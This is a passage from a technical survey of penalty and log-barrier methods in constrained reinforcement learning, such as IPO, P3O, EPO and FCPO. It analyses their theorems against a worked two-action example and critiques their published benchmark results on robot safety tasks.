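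In return, training converges steadily. With t = 20 and a policy learning rate of 1, each update near the solution roughly halves the remaining distance. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, IPO's penalty weight drops as soon as the cost does, so the policy does not oscillate around the solution.

A larger t brings the solution closer to the limit but makes the weight much more sensitive to p. At t = 100, the solution is p = 0.24. The weight doubles if p rises to 0.245 and reaches 10 at p = 0.249. With the same learning rate, an update overshoots the solution and lands more than twice as far from it as it started. Above a t of about 62, training settles only if the learning rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that, in general, a log barrier keeps the policy away from the limit only if the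 steps are small enough never to cross it. Liu and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their experiments, where a larger t led to higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence.

A further proof shows that the barrier lowers the objective by at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. In the two-action example the loss is exactly 1/t. The proof assumes that a policy where the gradient is zero is the best policy for the penalised objective. This is true of convex problems but not of neural networks in general. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) addresses this gap by showing that such stationary points are approximately optimal for the constrained problem itself.

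### IPO's own experiments

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and with a primal-dual method that used the same PPO objective, running each experiment with ten seeds. In Point-Gather, a robot collects two apples while avoiding eight bombs, with a cost limit of 0.1 bombs. In Point-Circle, the robot runs around a circle without leaving a safe zone, with a cost limit of 5. In HalfCheetah-Safe, a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit, with a cost limit of 50.

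IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower cost, although CPO converged faster. The primal-dual method matched IPO's final policy in Point-Gather but varied more during training. It did worst in Point-Circle and had the lowest reward in HalfCheetah-Safe. Liu and colleagues attribute the primal-dual method's poor results to its initial multiplier and learning rate, both 0.01, so the comparison mainly shows how hard that method is to tune. IPO has only one hyperparameter to tune, t. Reward and cost both rise with t, so they find a good value by binary search, which takes a few training runs per task. They report that the same value then works for other cost limits.

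IPO also stayed within the limits in three tasks that restricted the average cost per step, and in three versions of Point-Gather with separate limits for bombs and mines. It still found a satisfactory policy when random noise was added to the robot's actions at a level of 0.5, the middle of the three levels tested.

In another test, the Point-Gather limit was raised to 1, loose enough that it hardly mattered. IPO and CPO both earned almost as much reward as unconstrained training. CPO ended with about one bomb per episode, more than the 0.8 of an untrained policy, while IPO ended with about 0.25. IPO's barrier added safety here with almost no loss of reward. In a task where reward conflicts with the constraint, staying well below the limit lowers the reward.

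### When the logarithm is undefined

IPO's penalty is undefined for a policy that exceeds the limit, so training must start from a policy within it. The main Point-Gather experiment seems to have violated this condition, since an untrained policy hits about 0.8 bombs and the limit was 0.1. The pseudocode in Liu and colleagues' paper has no step for handling a starting policy that exceeds the limit.

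OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, extends IPO to policies whose cost is over the limit. It computes the weight as κ/(d − J_C), where κ plays the role of 1/t, caps the result, and uses the cap whenever the cost is over the limit. The weight there is therefore constant, as in an exact penalty, and the cap has to be large enough to bring the policy back under the limit. In the two-action example, a cap of 0.5 would let p rise to 1. IPO's scores in later comparisons may therefore depend on the cap as much as on the barrier.

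A feasible policy can run into the same problem, because training uses only an estimate of its cost. Suppose the policy in the two-action example has p = 0.20 and a batch contains 30 episodes. With t = 20, the weight is 1 if the policy takes action A six times, which is the average, and 3 if it takes A seven times. In 24% of batches it takes A eight or more times, which puts the estimated cost over the limit and makes the logarithm undefined.

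*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) handles such batches by truncation, replacing any measured budget below a small number *a* with *a*, so the weight never exceeds 1/(*ta*). This keeps the gradient finite, but a few unlucky episodes can still change the weight by a large factor.

### A permeable barrier

Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, replace the logarithm with a smooth function that is defined on both sides of the limit:

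softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)).

Here x is the surrogate estimate of the excess cost, multiplied by 1 − γ. The function is almost a straight line with slope 1 far above the limit, has slope ½ at the limit, and is almost flat far below it. The barrier is called permeable because some of the penalty extends into the feasible region, and more of it does when β is smaller.

The method also learns a weight χ, which starts low and follows the same update rule as a Lagrange multiplier. If χ multiplies the softplus, the total weight is χ / (1 + e^(−βx)). The method is then close to PPO-Lagrangian, except that the fraction of χ applied depends on the current cost. Because χ stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, training in the two-action example settles at p = 0.25 with χ = 2, without IPO's bias.

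The published objective and the theorem about it both omit the learned weight, which is essential. The theorem bounds the difference between the optimal values of the penalised and constrained problems by m ln(2)/β. In the two-action example without χ, the penalty's slope is always below 1, so the best policy is p = 1. Its penalised value is almost exactly 0.25, the same as the best feasible reward. The bound therefore holds even though this policy incurs four times the allowed cost.

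Dey and colleagues trained P2BPO and eight other algorithms in eight environments with a cost limit of 25, using three seeds and 15 million steps per run. They tested the trained policies for 128 episodes.

| Task | P2BPO: return | P2BPO: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 992 | 4.4 | 983 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid Run | 4,632 | 0 | 1,496 | 0 |
| Ball Circle | 728 | 25 | 675 | 17 |
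| Car Circle | 1,275 | 25 | 1,223 | 22 |
| Point Goal | 12 | 27 | 15 | 20 |
| Car Goal | 15 | 22 | 14 | 21 |
| Point Button | 3.8 | 24 | 4.2 | 26 |
| Car Button | −0.2 | 24 | 0.7 | 41 |

By their count, P2BPO had the highest return among the methods within the limit in seven of the eight tasks. Some of these wins are weak evidence for the method. All nine algorithms had zero cost in Humanoid Run, so the large difference in return there is unrelated to meeting the limit. In Car Button, P2BPO stayed within the limit but had a negative return. Their confidence intervals cover variation between test episodes, not between training runs. However, P2BPO's costs support the calculation above. They lie between 22 and 27 in the last six tasks, so the method leaves little of its budget unused.

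Dey and colleagues say PPO-Lagrangian's cost curves resemble sine waves, whereas P2BPO's cost followed the limit after the first few epochs. They also varied β in Humanoid Run, and the most permeable barrier did not give the steadiest training. The best result came from β = 10. With β = 1, the cost again moved in waves, as under a Lagrangian method, and the reward was poor. With β = 100, the cost fluctuated close to the limit.

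The formula suggests why. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 25, x is −0.25 at zero cost and 0 at the limit. For β = 1, the share of χ in force is 0.44 at zero cost and 0.50 at the limit. The penalty acts early but hardly responds to the current cost, so the method behaves much like an ordinary Lagrangian method with about half the multiplier. For β = 10, the share rises from 0.08 to 0.50 over the same range, so the penalty responds clearly to the cost. For β = 100, the share is below 0.01 even at a cost of 20, so the penalty switches on abruptly near the limit.

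### An incentive for staying below the limit

Dasgupta and Dey pursued the idea further with another colleague. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduce incrementally penalized proximal policy optimization (IP3O). For an excess cost x = J_C − d, its penalty is

ηx if x ≥ 0, and ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

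The second expression is negative, so a feasible policy receives a bonus, which approaches ηα as the cost falls. The IP3O paper presents this incentive as the method's new element and states that IPO penalises only after a violation. That is wrong, because the weight of IPO's log barrier is positive throughout the feasible region. Using an incentive instead of an early penalty also makes no difference to training, because the two differ only by a constant, which leaves the objective's gradient unchanged. In both cases a lower cost improves the objective, at a rate given by the weight. For IP3O the weight is η above the limit and ηe^(x/α) below it.

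In the two-action example with η above 1, the weight equals 1 at

p = 0.25 − α ln η.

With η = 2 and α = 0.1, training settles at p = 0.18, which loses 28% of the available reward. With α = 0.5, the bonus outweighs the reward everywhere, and p goes to 0. These results contradict one of the paper's theorems, under which the method reaches a solution of the original constrained problem whenever η is at least the optimal multiplier, which is 1 here. If η is exactly 1, every p from 0.25 to 1 has the same penalised value, so training may end far over the limit. A second theorem, which bounds the error, is more accurate in this respect because it includes a term proportional to ηα.

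Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on three groups of tasks with a cost limit of 25, setting α to 0.5 for running under a speed limit, 0.1 for goal and button tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and 1.0 for Bullet-Safety-Gym. IP3O had the fewest violations overall in the speed-limit and Bullet tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium it had slightly more than the best method, and its policies often exceeded the limit. The researchers acknowledge that the stricter setting in the Bullet tasks slightly reduced the reward. In a driving simulator, a multi-agent version earned about as much reward as the multi-agent baselines.

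In tests on two running robots, α = 0.1 gave higher reward but frequent violations. An α of 0.5 gave the best compliance at a reasonable reward, and larger values brought no significant improvement. This effect is surprisingly large. If costs enter the formula unscaled, the weight has already fallen to 5% of its maximum 3α from the limit, or 1.5 cost units for α = 0.5. Sampling noise in the measured cost can easily be several times larger than that distance.

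### Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

The third successor, introduced in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the logarithm but replaces its steepest part with a straight line. Its abbreviation, PCPO, is also used for an older method, which OmniSafe's *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* describes as a reward update followed by a projection back onto the constraint set. Both methods descend from CPO but have little else in common.

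In Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, the penalty weight is

1 / (τ(d − J_C)) if d − J_C ≥ 1/τ², and τ otherwise.

The parameter τ corresponds to IPO's t. For the default τ = 20, the weight rises to 20 when the cost is 0.0025 below the limit and stays there however large the violation becomes. The method can therefore start from an infeasible policy and always has a finite gradient. With exact cost estimates, it settles at p = 0.20 in the two-action example, as IPO does.

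Noise lowers that figure considerably. Suppose each update estimates the cost from 30 episodes but uses exact gradients. At p = 0.20, about a quarter of the batches then trigger a weight of 20, so the average weight is far above 1. It falls to 1 only at about p = 0.12. Of the available reward of 0.25, the barrier loses 0.05 and noise loses another 0.08.

When the policy is near the limit, Yang and colleagues add an intrinsic reward (a bonus that the algorithm generates itself) for actions that strongly affect cost. The formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so it gives the same bonus for raising the cost as for lowering it by the same amount, although they say that it encourages safe behaviour. They use a trust-region policy update, as in TRPO.

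The experiments cover four robots running under a speed limit, with six seeds each. The cost limits are half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. For the AAAI conference version, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to include IPO, which exceeded the cost limit in three of the four tasks, and APPO, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with a quadratic penalty. The table shows average returns, and average costs with 95% confidence intervals.

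| Robot and cost limit | Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization | TRPO-Lagrangian | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | return 1,342, cost 239 ± 3 | return 1,307, cost 259 ± 40 | return 1,150, cost 249 ± 4 |
| Walker, 333 | return 3,572, cost 313 ± 18 | return 2,785, cost 295 ± 61 | return 2,798, cost 336 ± 8 |
| Ant, 465 | return 3,752, cost 449 ± 8 | return 3,444, cost 467 ± 110 | return 3,469, cost 460 ± 4 |
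| HalfCheetah, 450 | return 3,747, cost 432 ± 16 | return 3,303, cost 515 ± 294 | return 3,373, cost 449 ± 4 |

The proactive method met all four cost limits and, in each task, had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. Its costs also varied far less between runs than those of TRPO-Lagrangian. In two circle tasks with a limit of 100, it finished with costs of about 89 and again had the highest return. When the trained running policies were tested on ten new seeds, two robots slightly exceeded their cost limits, Hopper with an average cost of 252.5 and Ant with 465.9.

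It is doubtful that the part of the penalty that acts below the limit produced these results. With τ = 20, the weight reaches 1 only when the cost is 0.05 below the limit, a negligible margin for a limit of 250. Unless the code rescales the costs, training switches between almost no penalty and a weight of 20, and noise alone could explain final costs 3 to 6% below the limits. The units are unclear because the pseudocode compares the limit with a discounted cost, which could never exceed 100 in these tasks.

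The choice of hyperparameters also favoured the new method. Yang and colleagues capped the multiplier of TRPO-Lagrangian at 2, a tenth of the maximum weight of their own penalty. They tuned the coefficient of the intrinsic reward separately for each setting but kept the baselines' parameters fixed. They also ran their method without the intrinsic reward and with other penalty functions, and found that the full version was the most stable. One of the alternatives, τ(J_C − d)², is a poor comparison because it penalises a cost below the limit as heavily as one equally far above it.

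The paper also claims to prove that its method accumulates fewer violations than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without bound. The proof derives a lower bound on each method's improvement per update and shows that the bound is higher for the paper's method. This does not prove the claim, because a higher lower bound does not imply a larger actual improvement, and an improvement in the penalised objective does not imply a lower cost.

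### Early penalties and oscillation

All three successors are based on the claim that a penalty inside the feasible region reduces oscillation. In the two-action example, damping depends on how quickly the weight rises with cost at the solution. This rate is t for IPO, β/2 for P2BPO, 1/α for IP3O and τ for Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, compared with zero for an ordinary Lagrange multiplier and K_P for a PID controller. A weight that is high well before the limit but hardly changes with cost provides almost no damping, which is consistent with the oscillations Dey and colleagues saw at β = 1.

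APPO, whose quadratic penalty acts only when cost exceeds the limit, shows that costs can be fairly steady without an early penalty. Its cost intervals in the table above range from ±4 to ±8, against ±3 to ±18 for the proactive method. These intervals measure variation between runs rather than oscillation within a run, but Yang and colleagues also observed that APPO kept its cost relatively stable throughout training on the circle tasks, although its final performance there was lower.

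A more direct benefit of acting early is that the policy settles below the limit, which reduces violations even if the cost oscillates just as strongly. For example, a cost that swings by 10 on either side of its average regularly exceeds a limit of 25 if the average is 20, but never if it is 14. A Lagrangian method can obtain the same margin from a lower cost limit, such as 239 instead of 250 for Hopper. Such a run would separate the effect of the barrier from that of the margin, but the published comparisons give every method the same limit.

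## Exact penalties: P3O and its smoothed successor

A log barrier keeps the policy's cost below the limit, whereas an exact penalty lets the cost reach it. The exact penalty is zero for every feasible policy and grows linearly once the cost exceeds the limit. If the slope is steep enough, the policy with the best penalised score also solves the constrained problem, so the penalty weight can stay finite. Zhang and colleagues brought this idea from classical optimisation to deep reinforcement learning in penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O).

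### How P3O updates the policy

P3O maximises

L_R − κ max(0, L_C),

where L_R is PPO's clipped objective for reward, L_C is its pessimistic counterpart for cost, and κ is the penalty weight. L_C estimates how far the changed policy will be over the limit, multiplied by 1 − γ. While this estimate is negative, the maximum is zero and P3O is ordinary PPO. While it is positive, every gradient step subtracts κ times the cost gradient. A problem with several constraints has one such maximum for each of them, all with the same κ. Unlike IPO, P3O can start from a policy that exceeds the limit.

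Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and stores a batch, which holds 30,000 steps in most of the experiments.
2. The reward critic and the cost critic turn the batch into advantages.
3. The optimiser takes repeated gradient steps on the objective and recalculates both clipped terms after each one. It stops early if the average KL divergence from the old policy exceeds 0.01.
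4. Both critics adjust their predictions to the observed returns and costs.

The full algorithm also multiplies κ by a factor above 1 after every gradient step, up to a maximum, because the right value differs between tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that a simpler method also works, in which κ stays fixed at 20 and the advantages in each batch are normalised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

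Normalisation matters because the right κ would otherwise depend on the scale of the rewards, as the right multiplier does. When both advantages are normalised, the penalty weight in the original units is κ times the spread of the reward advantages divided by the spread of the cost advantages. If those spreads are 2 and 0.5, a κ of 20 acts like a weight of 80. The spreads change as the agent learns, so a fixed κ is not a constant penalty weight in the sense of the theory below.

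Normalisation also affects when the penalty switches off within an update. If the advantages are normally distributed, clipping at 0.2 lets the cost term fall by at most about 0.16. With γ = 0.99, each unit of excess cost adds 0.01 to the same term. The penalty therefore stays on for the whole update if the policy's cost exceeds the limit by more than about 16 units. With a smaller excess, it can switch off partway through, as soon as the estimated cost term turns negative.

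### When a penalty is exact

According to Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions whenever κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. The two-action example, where the multiplier is 1, is a simple test. Its penalised objective, p − κ max(0, p − 0.25), has slope 1 up to the limit and slope 1 − κ beyond it.

With κ = 2, the objective's slope changes from 1 to −1 at the limit, so the best policy is p = 0.25, consistent with the theorem. With κ = 0.5, the objective keeps rising and the best policy is p = 1. With κ = 1, the objective is flat beyond the limit, so every p from 0.25 to 1 is optimal, as with IP3O, although only p = 0.25 solves the constrained problem. The theorem is therefore wrong when κ equals the multiplier, and κ has to be strictly greater.

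The error is in the part of the proof that rules out infeasible solutions, where a chain of inequalities, none of them strict, is presented as a contradiction. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) give a short proof with the strict condition, although the theorem about their own algorithm again allows equality. The borderline case hardly matters in practice, since nobody knows the multiplier exactly and users choose κ with a margin.

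The kink at the limit is essential because a quadratic penalty, κ(p − 0.25)² above the limit, has zero slope there and cannot offset a reward that is still rising. With the quadratic penalty, the best policy in the example is p = 0.25 + 1/(2κ), which is 0.5 for κ = 2 and 0.275 for κ = 20. It reaches 0.25 only as κ goes to infinity. More generally, according to Belouadah and colleagues, smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight to be exact, while certain non-smooth ones are exact at a finite weight under additional regularity conditions.

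The exact penalty κ max(0, x), where x is the cost minus the limit, is also the largest value that λx can take when the Lagrange multiplier λ lies between 0 and κ. P3O thus behaves like a Lagrangian method whose multiplier switches instantly to κ when the cost is over the limit and to 0 when it is under. It has no delay at the start of training and no integral term that could oscillate out of phase with the cost.

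### Where the proof needs convexity

A more serious gap is the assumption that the constrained optimum also maximizes the Lagrangian, J_R − λ(J_C − d). Zhang and colleagues derive this from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard equations for a constrained optimum. But these only require the gradient of the Lagrangian to be zero at the optimum, which is enough only in convex problems. IPO's proof has the same gap. Milosevic and colleagues make the requirement explicit by assuming a concave objective and a convex constraint.

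A small change to the two-action example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an episode has two steps that the agent cannot tell apart, so it chooses A with the same probability p in both. Each choice of A incurs a cost of 0.5, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it chooses A twice. The cost return is then p and the reward return is p². With a cost limit of 0.25, the best feasible policy is p = 0.25, and the multiplier is 2p = 0.5.

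A κ of 0.6 exceeds the multiplier, so it would be sufficient under Theorem 1. But the penalised value is 0.0625 at p = 0.25 and 1 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55 at p = 1, so the best penalised policy incurs four times the allowed cost. p = 0.25 is the best choice only if κ is above 1.25. At κ = 0.6 the limit is still a local optimum, and a policy that overshoots slightly will return to it. If noise pushes p above 0.3, however, the reward grows faster than the penalty and training continues to p = 1.

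The problem comes from the restricted set of policies. An agent that could remember its first choice would pick A twice in a quarter of its episodes and earn 0.25. Over all policies with such memory, the optimization problem is convex in a suitable form, and any κ above 1 is exact. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so it is closer to the restricted agent. Theorem 1 gives good reason to expect that some finite κ works for networks, but the multiplier at the solution does not determine how large κ must be.

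### Why a larger κ is not always safer

If κ only has to be large enough, it may seem best to choose a huge one. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a reason against this. P3O estimates the effect of a policy change on states that the old policy visited, while the changed policy may visit others. Their proof bounds the resulting error in the objective by

(1 + κm) γε√(2δ) / (1 − γ),

where m is the number of constraints, δ is the KL divergence between the two policies, and ε is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, for reward or cost. The bound grows in proportion to κ because every error in the cost estimate enters the objective κ times over.

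For P3O's settings (κ = 20, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and one constraint), the bound is about 294ε. The part of the objective that depends on the new policy cannot exceed 21ε, so the bound is uninformative at this step size. It becomes informative only if δ is below about 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than the threshold at which P3O stops an update. The theorem gives the correct direction of the trade-off, but it does not help in choosing κ.

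Noise in the cost estimate is a more practical reason to keep κ moderate. Suppose again that each update in the two-action example takes one exact gradient step but estimates the cost from 30 episodes. The policy then settles where the average weight, which is κ times the share of batches that trigger the penalty, equals 1. With κ = 2, half of the batches must trigger the penalty, which happens at p = 0.25. With κ = 20, only one in twenty must, so the policy settles at about p = 0.14 and loses 44% of the available reward, even though the penalty is exact. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes a related problem for penalty methods in general, where combining estimates of the constraint's value and slope makes the gradient estimate biased.

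Even without noise, the policy does not settle at the kink under a constant step size. With κ = 2 and a learning rate of 1, p moves back and forth across the limit in steps of about 0.035. With κ = 20, one step from p = 0.26 moves p to 0.009, where the reward gradient is so small that returning to the limit takes more than 100 updates. P3O avoids such jumps by taking many small steps per batch and checking the cost estimate after each one. The swings then shrink with the learning rate, but each correction still grows with κ.

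### P3O's own experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. FOCOPS first calculates the ideal updated policy without regard to the network, then trains the network to imitate it. They ran five seeds per task using the code base from the 2019 Safety Gym study. AntCircle is a version of the ant's circle task from the CPO experiments, with a cost limit of 50. PointGather is a version of the apples-and-bombs task from the IPO experiments, with a limit of 0.5 bombs per episode. The table shows averages with 95% confidence intervals.

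| Algorithm | AntCircle: return | AntCircle: cost | PointGather: return | PointGather: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O had the highest return in both tasks. Zhang and colleagues report gains over CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS of 15%, 24% and 9% in AntCircle, and of 34%, 23% and 31% in PointGather. These figures match, to within about two percentage points, the difference in return divided by P3O's own return. Dividing by each baseline's return, as is usual, gives mostly larger gains of 18%, 34% and 9% in AntCircle, and 47%, 31% and 46% in PointGather.

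Some of P3O's gain in AntCircle comes from using more of the allowed cost. P3O used 92% of it, FOCOPS 69% and PPO-Lagrangian 55%. A well-tuned Lagrangian method should end close to the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian had probably not settled, and a different multiplier setting might have narrowed the gap. The confidence intervals of P3O and FOCOPS also overlap in this task. The result in PointGather is clearer, since P3O earned much more reward than FOCOPS at the same average cost. But that cost was 0.51, just over the limit, so the claim that P3O satisfies the hard constraint is slightly too strong. The reward in PointGather also deducts a point for every bomb, so reward and safety conflict less than usual.

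Zhang and colleagues also trained P3O, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym's goal task with the Point robot, using the usual cost limit of 25, and show the results as training curves. CPO reached a high return, but its cost stayed over the limit, as in the 2019 benchmark. Across their tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's curves fluctuated most, while P3O's return rose with its cost near the limit.

In further AntCircle runs with other cost limits, the final cost was close to each limit, and performance was similar over a wide range of κ. In a navigation task with separate limits for hazards (25) and pillars (20), agents penalized for only one kept that cost down but not the other. With both penalties, P3O met both limits but earned a lower return. The task also shows why a penalty has to work as conditions change. At first the robot violated the hazard limit but rarely hit a pillar, because it moved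 too little to reach one. The pillar limit became difficult to meet only once the robot had learned to drive fast.

### A limit for every state

An average cost limit allows a few very bad episodes. Members of the same group therefore applied the exact penalty to individual states. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, train a driving policy to maximise the average over stored states of

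Q(s, π(s)) − κ max(0, Q_C(s, π(s)) − δ),

where Q predicts future reward, Q_C predicts future cost, and δ is now a limit on that predicted cost. The maximum is inside the average, so a safe state cannot make up for a dangerous one. With δ = 0.1, a cost discount of 0.99 and a cost of 1 for every unsafe step, a certain collision at any point in the next 229 steps breaks the limit. The constraint has a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. An older method called Feasible Actor-Critic learns all of them with an additional neural network, whereas the exact penalty replaces them with a single κ, set to 5.

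On a task where a car must stay below a speed limit, the exact penalty had the highest return of five safe methods (685) and the lowest cost (5.4 per episode). Feasible Actor-Critic had a return of 632 and a cost of 7.8, and an ordinary Lagrangian method had a return of 566 and a cost of 7.3. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with other traffic, the penalty was competitive but not best. Cars trained with it reached their destination in 73% of episodes at a cost of 4.3, compared with 68% and 3.3 for Feasible Actor-Critic. The learning curves were almost the same for every sufficiently large κ, but a small κ could leave the cost high.

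No finite κ makes a state-wise penalty exact in a state from which a collision is already unavoidable, because no action there meets the limit and the multiplier is therefore infinite. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* and add a second stage, a layer that changes the proposed action before the agent acts. It does so in up to 20 small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the predicted cost.

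They tested both stages on a walking robot with a speed limit. Without any constraint, the robot broke the limit in 95% of its steps. The penalty alone reduced this to 5.1%, the correction alone to 39%, and the two together to 0.6%. The penalty reduced violations more than the correction did, because the correction succeeds only if the proposed action is already nearly safe. Even so, the penalty alone left some violations when the aim was to have none. The extra layer made each decision about five times slower, though still fast enough for 400 decisions per second.

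### The objection to the kink

The kink that makes P3O's penalty exact is also the feature that later researchers criticise most. Hazra and colleagues attribute P3O's weak returns on running tasks to the sharp change in gradient near the limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, argue that the penalty loses gradient information at the limit, where the best policy often lies, and that a linear penalty is too weak for a policy far over the limit.

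Below the cost limit, P3O's penalty contributes no gradient, so a policy just under the limit is updated as if cost did not exist. Just above the limit, the full penalty gradient applies. The gradient is well defined on both sides but jumps at the limit, and noise in the cost estimate determines which side applies to a given batch. Smoothing out the jump makes training steadier, but the penalty is no longer exact.

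The method that Gao and colleagues propose, exterior penalty policy optimization (EPO), combines a linear and a quadratic penalty:

(1/μ) [αF + (1 − α)F²],

where F is the excess cost after normalisation, or zero if the policy is feasible, and 1/μ is the penalty weight. (*SafeRL-Kit* uses the same abbreviation for its state-wise penalty.) Two critics, together called the penalty metric network, learn to predict the linear and the quadratic part. The mixture itself is not learned. The researchers set α to 1 for F up to ½, to ½ for F between ½ and 1, and to 0 above that.

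With this rule, the weight on the cost gradient is 1/μ for small violations, (½ + F)/μ for medium ones and 2F/μ for large ones, so it never falls as the violation grows. The penalty drops from 0.5/μ to 0.375/μ as F passes ½, but this doesn't affect training, which uses only the slope. EPO has the same kinked penalty as P3O close to the limit, but gives the cost gradient more weight when the violation is larger.

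Gao and colleagues prove that the best penalised policies approach a solution of the constrained problem as μ goes to 0. This is the classical guarantee for penalties that act outside the feasible region, and it assumes that training finds the global optimum for every μ. It also requires the penalty weight 1/μ to grow without bound, which an exact penalty is meant to avoid. For α = 1, however, they show that any 1/μ strictly greater than the largest multiplier is enough, which corrects the borderline case in P3O's theorem.

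The version that Gao and colleagues actually train replaces F with the smooth function ln(1 + e^F), where F may now be negative, and multiplies the penalty by e^F, which is held constant when taking the gradient. The penalty then also applies inside the feasible region, as in P2BPO. In the two-action example with unscaled costs, p settles at 0.73 for μ = 1, at 0.25 for μ = 0.5, and at 0.10 for μ = 0.4. Below μ = 0.34, the policy never takes action A. The solution lies on the limit only if 1/μ is exactly twice the multiplier. Gao and colleagues claim that this version converges to the feasible region. It does in the example, but the policy can end up far from the best feasible one. The advantage is that the weight changes gradually, so with a small enough learning rate p settles without jumping across the limit.

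The formula for the clipped cost term also uses a minimum where P3O uses a maximum. If the code follows the formula, a costly action that has become much more likely within an update stops contributing to the cost gradient, just when a correction is most needed.

### What the smoothed penalty achieved

Gao and colleagues tested EPO with three seeds on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and on four running or swimming robots, all with a cost limit of 25. They report that on the navigation tasks, where training starts from an infeasible policy, EPO reduced cost faster than the baselines and caused fewer violations while doing so. P3O's cost fell slowly on these tasks, which supports the claim that a linear penalty is too weak when the policy is far from feasible. On the harder goal and button tasks for the Point robot, most baselines met the limit by giving up reward, and EPO earned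 more reward than they did.

PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than EPO with the HalfCheetah and Humanoid robots, although its cost oscillated widely around the limit. CPO improved faster than EPO on the ant but took more than twice as long to train because of its matrix calculations.

An ablation on the easier goal task for Point compares EPO with simplified versions. Mixing the linear and quadratic critics worked better than using either alone, and the smooth penalty trained more steadily than the kinked one, especially near the limit. This is the most direct evidence for the objection to the kink, but it comes from a single task. The smooth penalty also begins to act below the limit, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the gentler slope and the earlier start.

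C3PO, a method from Milosevic and colleagues, keeps the kink in the penalty but moves it. Each update may use only a fraction w of the remaining cost budget, and anything beyond that incurs a linear penalty. Setting w = 1 gives P3O. With their setting of w = 0.05, a policy that always uses its full allowance has 95% of its budget left after one update and about 0.6% after 100. The policy approaches the limit gradually, but unlike with a log barrier or a smoothed penalty, its final position does not depend on the penalty weight. In eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, C3PO finished under the cost limit of 25 in six. In the other two, its cost was 38 (Point goal) and 53 (Car button).

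### Joining a penalty to a trust region

A penalty makes CPO's separate recovery step unnecessary, because it lowers the objective for policies that break the limit instead of excluding them. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this to combine penalties with trust regions in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, FCPO, maximises the reward surrogate minus an exact penalty with weight σ, subject to a cap on the KL divergence from the old policy. It uses the same calculation whether or not the policy is feasible.

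Sun and colleagues prove that, for a large enough σ, the penalised objective never gets worse from one update to the next. A feasible policy stays feasible while its reward improves, and the violation of an infeasible one never increases. The theorem applies to an idealised algorithm that adds the worst-case error of each surrogate to the objective and the constraint. They note that these terms may force very small steps, so they test a version without the guarantee, which replaces the terms with a trust region that PPO's clipping approximates.

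To handle the kink, FCPO uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a difficult problem into easier ones and solves them in turn. It introduces a slack variable for the distance between the cost and the limit. The policy update then contains only a smooth quadratic term, and a separate formula for the slack variable deals with the kink. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the two in agreement. Working through the formulas for the slack variable and the multiplier gives a simple rule:

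λ ← min(σ, max(0, λ + qL_C)),

where L_C is the estimated excess cost and q is a positive constant. This is the ordinary multiplier rule with an upper bound of σ. P3O's weight jumps between 0 and κ, whereas FCPO's multiplier moves gradually between 0 and σ. The quadratic term adds a part that responds to the current excess, and Sun and colleagues themselves compare the result to a PID controller.

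Sun and colleagues trained FCPO, P3O, CPO, FOCOPS and a PID Lagrangian method for 10 million steps on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. In the final evaluation, FCPO had the highest return in all eight tasks and met the limit in six, exceeding it in the Point and Car goal tasks with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. P3O's returns in those two tasks were 0.8 and −0.1, against FCPO's 21 and 24. Sun and colleagues attribute P3O's low returns to a penalty weight that is hard to tune and policies that became too cautious. The noise calculation for κ = 20 is consistent with this explanation, although Zhang and colleagues' own curves for Point show P3O learning the task.

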